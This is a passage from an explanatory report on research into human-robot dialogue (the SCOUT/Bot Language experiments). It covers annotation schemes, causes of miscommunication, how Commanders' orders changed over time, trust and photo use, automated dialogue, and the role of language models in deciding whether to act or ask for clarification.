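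Following a whole route is still harder than interpreting a single order. *VLN-Zero* (2025) reports that its system, which uses GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 without training on the task, succeeded on 42.4% of routes through unseen buildings in Room-to-Room, a standard simulated test. The previous best system of this kind succeeded on 25.3%. These figures can't be compared with ScoutBot's 75%, which measures the choice of one reply and involves no movement.

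Models trained specifically for navigation can also follow spoken-style directions in real rooms. In the *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026), a robot dog walks about 22 meters through an exhibition hall it has not seen before, using furniture, doorways and signs as landmarks. In an apartment, it follows step-by-step verbal instructions between the bedroom, living room and bathroom.

In 2024 Bonial and colleagues were reluctant to rely on language models for disaster relief, because the models could invent facts and propose plans that a robot could not carry out. They cited a 2023 evaluation in which GPT-4, the best model tested, produced executable plans 12% of the time on average. That figure is several model generations old, but plans still need to be checked before a robot acts on them.

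The poor connections that shaped Bot Language are still a problem for systems that depend on online models. *CATNAV* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that uses an online model to judge where it can safely walk. The robot stores its earlier judgments and reuses them in similar scenes, which cuts one type of query by 85.7%. It still needs the internet, which the researchers say limits its use in places without communications. They plan to transfer the model's reasoning to a smaller model that runs on the robot.

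## What the dialogues showed about shared understanding and clarification

The dialogue wizard had to decide whether to pass on each order or ask about it. Before software could learn from those decisions, the researchers had to mark where each one occurred in the transcripts and what led up to it.

### Annotating a conversation on two floors

Traum, Henry and colleagues, in *Dialogue Structure Annotation for Multi-Floor Interaction*, describe the scheme they used. Annotators first group the utterances into transaction units. For every later utterance in a unit, they then mark its antecedent, meaning the earlier utterance it most directly relates to, and the type of relation. There are three broad types:

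- An expansion links two utterances by the same speaker on the same floor.
- A response links utterances by different speakers on the same floor.
- A translation carries content from one floor to the other.

The doorway exchange, in which the Commander said "proceed through the doorway" and the wizard saw more than one, contains examples of all three:

| Relation | What it marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
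| Continue (expansion) | The speaker adds to an order | "and take a picture" |
| Processing (response) | The wizard has heard the order but has not yet shown any understanding of it | "processing" |
| Missing information (response) | The wizard points out a problem without asking for anything | "I see more than one doorway." |
| Clarification request (response) | The wizard asks the Commander to solve the problem | "The one to my left?" |
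| Repair (response) | The Commander solves it | "the doorway to your left" |
| Translation to the navigation wizard | The order crosses to the second floor | "move to Foyer - Kitchen doorway" |
| Acknowledgment, doing (response) | The action is under way | "moving" |
| Acknowledgment, done (response) | The action is complete | "done and sent" |
| Translation to the Commander | The report crosses back | "done, sent" |

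(In the SCOUT paper, Lukin and colleagues print the labels only as far as the repair. The later ones here follow from the scheme's definitions.)

The annotation shows which part of the Commander's order caused the trouble. It marks the first part as the antecedent of both the wizard's remark and the wizard's question, although the request for a picture came last. The Commander answered the question within two seconds. The wizard then took almost 23 seconds to send the navigation wizard the first instruction.

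A translation label shows that the wizard passed on an order, but the wizard's wording may differ in meaning from the Commander's. In this example, the Commander said "through" the doorway, but the wizard wrote "move to" the doorway.

To check the scheme, up to five people annotated the same three dialogues. They agreed least about where transaction units began and ended, scoring between 0.48 and 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Commanders often added to an order bit by bit, and the annotators disagreed about whether each addition started a new unit. The team decided that an addition belongs to the same unit only until the wizard starts acting on the order. Agreement on units rose to 0.93 in a second test on one dialogue.

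Bonial and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.85 for units and from 0.83 to 0.93 for relations after a later revision, which added labels for translations that depend on the situation. For example, "Go to the door ahead" can mean different doors depending on where the robot is, so software cannot learn the right translation from the words alone.

### What went wrong with orders

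Traum and colleagues annotated the 60 dialogues from Experiments 1 and 2, which contained 2,230 transaction units. In 74% of the units, the wizard could pass on the Commander's order or series of orders without clarification. About 11% contained an order that needed repair. The Commander and wizard resolved 82% of those cases. In the rest, the Commander typically gave up on the order or moved on to something unrelated.

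Lukin, Pollard and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue*, sorted the problems in the same 60 dialogues by cause. They counted an order as a miscommunication if the robot's next message asked for clarification or indicated that it could not comply. This happened with 216 of 1,981 orders, or 11%. (The paper gives the figure as 16%, which does not fit its own counts.)

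| Cause | Number | Commander's order | Wizard's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 88 | "leave the room and go to your left" | Asks how far left to go |
| Ambiguous object | 86 | "can you move forward to take a picture of the object" | Asks for another description of the object |
| Unclear request | 24 | Take a picture "at the west north east and south position" | Asks the Commander to repeat the positions |
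| Impossible action | 12 | "move around the cone into the next room" | Explains that there is too little space and offers to get as close as possible |
| Ability the robot lacks | 6 | "turn on video camera" | Explains that the connection cannot carry video and offers a photo |

The first two causes account for four-fifths of the cases, though the endpoint rule adds to the first.

The wizard's best reply depends on who has the missing information. When an order is ambiguous, only the Commander knows which object it refers to, so the wizard has to ask. But if the robot cannot fit through a gap, asking the Commander a question won't help, and it is more useful to explain the problem and suggest an alternative.

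Sometimes neither the Commander nor the dialogue wizard could see that an order was impossible. *Navigating to Success in Multi-Modal Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lukin, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the Commander told the robot to go to the right side of an orange cone. The dialogue wizard passed the order on, and the navigation wizard replied, "I don't think I'll fit". The dialogue wizard told the Commander and proposed moving further to the right instead, and the Commander accepted. In an automated robot, the navigation software would likewise need a way to report such problems to the dialogue software.

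Old photos also caused trouble. One Commander told the robot to continue down the hallway "underneath the overhead light". The light was in the Commander's latest photo, but the robot had since moved and the light was no longer in view. Almost 46 seconds later, the wizard replied that there was no overhead light in sight and offered a new photo. After seeing the new photo, the Commander sent the robot to the right of a red bucket instead.

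Offering a new photo gave both sides the same view again. Asking "which light?" would not have helped, because the Commander had no reason to think the earlier photo was out of date.

### Why the robot reported back

Questions were only a small part of how the two sides maintained shared understanding. Traum and colleagues counted about seven times as many acknowledgments (3,998) as utterances that dealt with clarification (569, including the Commanders' repairs).

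The robot's messages gave different amounts of information. "Processing" meant only that the robot had heard something. "I'll move forward three feet" also told the Commander how the robot had understood the order. It came before the robot moved, so a Commander who had said "five feet" could still object. "Done" came too late to prevent a mistake and did not reveal what the robot had done.

In Experiment 1, some Commanders took silence for failure and issued new orders. Bonial and colleagues reported anecdotally that this seemed to happen less often after the team added "Hmm..." and the paraphrases in Experiment 2, but they had not yet measured it.

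A new order issued too early can cause confusion. In one of Traum and colleagues' examples, the Commander asks for another picture while the robot is still driving to a cone. The next report, "done", refers to the drive. If the Commander took it to refer to the picture, they would mistake the old photo on the screen for the new one. The wizard reports the picture separately with "sent".

### From feet to doorways

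The Commanders changed how they gave orders as they gained experience. In *Exploring Variation of Natural Human Commands to a Robot*, Marge, Bonial and colleagues (2017) studied the ten Commanders in Experiment 1. They looked only at what each Commander said before the robot first responded to an order, so the wizard's questions about that order could not affect its wording.

Of the 638 orders to drive or turn that included details of the movement, 75% gave a distance or angle and 37% mentioned a landmark (some did both). The share of landmarks grew from one session to the next:

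| Session | Metric and landmark references | Metric | Landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 177 | 73% | 27% |
| First main trial | 333 | 70% | 30% |
| Second main trial | 316 | 64% | 36% |

The difference between the two main trials was statistically significant. Six Commanders used a larger share of landmarks in the second trial, three used a smaller share, and one used the same share.

Marge and colleagues think that Commanders grew more comfortable with the robot and began to talk to it more as they would to a person, since people often use landmarks when directing each other. The wizard may also have taught them to use landmarks by reminding them that they could name an object or a distance. In the paper's example, a Commander says only "Move forward", gets this reminder, and then says "Move to the yellow cone ahead of you". The study cannot separate the effect of growing comfort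 from that of the wizard's reminders.

Metric instructions remained more common, probably in part because of what Commanders could see. Doors were the most common landmark, with 139 of 380 mentions, followed by rooms, hallways and walls. These all appeared on the map, but smaller objects were visible only in photos, often from an odd angle. One Commander called a barrel "the round object". The robot also did not recognize the names of the objects Commanders were searching for. When the wizard asked for another description, some Commanders stopped using the object as a landmark instead of describing it.

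### Longer orders and trust

In Lukin and colleagues' 2018 study of 20 Commanders, orders also became longer, from an average of 6.1 words in practice to 7.3 in the first main trial and 8.1 in the second. The share of orders that combined several actions, such as "face your starting position and send a picture", rose from 22% to 36%.

Individual Commanders differed far more than this. One combined actions in 2% of orders and another in 71%. Average order length across Commanders ranged from 4 to 15 words.

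Combined orders led to miscommunication 18% of the time, compared with 8% for single-action orders. A combined order has more parts that can go wrong, so the higher rate does not necessarily make combining a bad strategy. If each part carried the same 8% risk as a single order, about 15% of two-part orders would lead to miscommunication, and a larger share of longer ones would. The extra parts can also make an order clearer. If a Commander sends the robot through a door to photograph a chair, the chair may show which door the Commander means. When single-action orders failed, ambiguity was more often the reason than when combined orders failed.

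After each main trial, Commanders filled in a 40-item questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Those who reported more trust tended to give longer orders (a correlation of 0.33). They also tended to combine actions more, but this result was statistically uncertain. The researchers suggest that people speak more freely to a robot they consider competent, but success with long orders could also have led Commanders to trust the robot more. The researchers had only two scores from each person, so they could not control for differences between individuals.

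### Did more photos help?

In their 2023 study, Lukin and colleagues examined whether the way Commanders communicated affected how well they searched. The study covered 20 main trials by ten Commanders. On average, they counted 58% of the 15 doorways and 61% of the shovels or shoes, explored 67% of the rooms and hallways, and received 34.5 photos per trial (range 13 to 88).

Commanders counted more of the doorways in trials with more photos. They also explored more of the building, although the researchers had expected photos to take time away from exploring. Commanders could keep looking at the last photo while the robot moved, so an extra photo may have taken little time. People who reach more rooms also have more to photograph, so the photos may not have caused the wider exploration.

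The number of photos had no clear relationship with how many shovels or shoes Commanders found, even though these objects were visible only in photos. The building contained just three shovels and five shoes, which left little room for scores to vary. Commanders who gave more orders did worse at counting doorways, perhaps because they paid less attention to the map. These results are tentative because the researchers ran about a dozen tests on 20 trials, and the link between photos and doorway counts barely reached statistical significance.

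Most Commanders asked for one forward-facing photo at a time. One Commander instead had the robot turn in a full circle and take a picture every 45 degrees, which a single order could accomplish. This Commander explored a large area and found nearly all the objects, but one person's success is weak evidence that the method works.

### When software replaced the dialogue wizard

*Let's do that first!* (Marge, Gervits and colleagues, 2020) compared the instructions people gave to robots and to other people for unfamiliar sequences of actions, and found that they were more direct with robots. With other people, they spent more of the conversation updating each other's beliefs. Recordings of people instructing each other are therefore an imperfect guide to how people will instruct a robot.

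Marge and colleagues report that in Experiment 4, where software replaced the dialogue wizard, the ten Commanders could still complete tasks despite occasional errors. When the software misunderstood, the Commanders could recover as they would in ordinary conversation, for example by canceling an order. They received 691 photos, compared with 835 in Experiment 1 and 565 in Experiment 2.

The conversation itself changed a good deal. The comparison uses 30 dialogues from each experiment:

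| | Experiments 1–3, human wizard | Experiment 4, software |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken by Commanders | 9,883–11,453 | 10,633 |
| Different words they used | 661–738 | 320 |
| Commander utterances | 1,819–2,545 | 3,200 |
| Messages to Commanders | 1,779–3,370 | 6,215 |

Commanders said about as much as before, but in shorter pieces and with a much smaller vocabulary. The software got a quarter of their words wrong, once transcribing "turn right 45 degrees" as "turn right for you to grieve", so they had reason to stick to phrases that had already worked.

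Lukin and colleagues suspect that the increase in messages to Commanders reflects more miscommunication. Some of the increase could be extra feedback, since software can send progress messages without effort. Telling the two apart would require a count of failed orders.

The researchers also ran the experiments one after another with different people, rather than assigning people at random to a human wizard or to software. Chance and the age gap (an average of 29, compared with 42 to 44 in the earlier groups) may therefore account for part of the change. The researchers introduced the speech recognizer and the reply software together, so the experiment cannot show which had more effect.

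### Language models and the decision to ask

A language model that turns orders into robot actions has to choose between acting and asking, as the wizard did. Bonial and colleagues use the overhead light to explain why interpreting the order is not enough. A system could correctly work out that the Commander wants it to continue down the hallway, but then look for the light and not find it. Unless the system can also keep track of the conversation, it has no way to explain the problem or learn what the Commander meant.

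In the 2024 SCOUT paper, Lukin and colleagues acknowledge that language models can produce plans without a collection of dialogues. They argue that the models lack the detailed knowledge of conversation that SCOUT's annotations provide, but this claim is not based on a test.

A robot can reach the right doorway by guessing, so navigation scores do not show whether it can tell when to ask for clarification. SCOUT's annotations could support a more direct test, in which a model receives the dialogue and photos up to each order and must choose whether to act or ask. The test would have to penalize needless questions as well as missed ones. It would also have to allow for the wizard's strict endpoint rule, since a Commander might be just as happy with a model that chose a sensible distance without asking.
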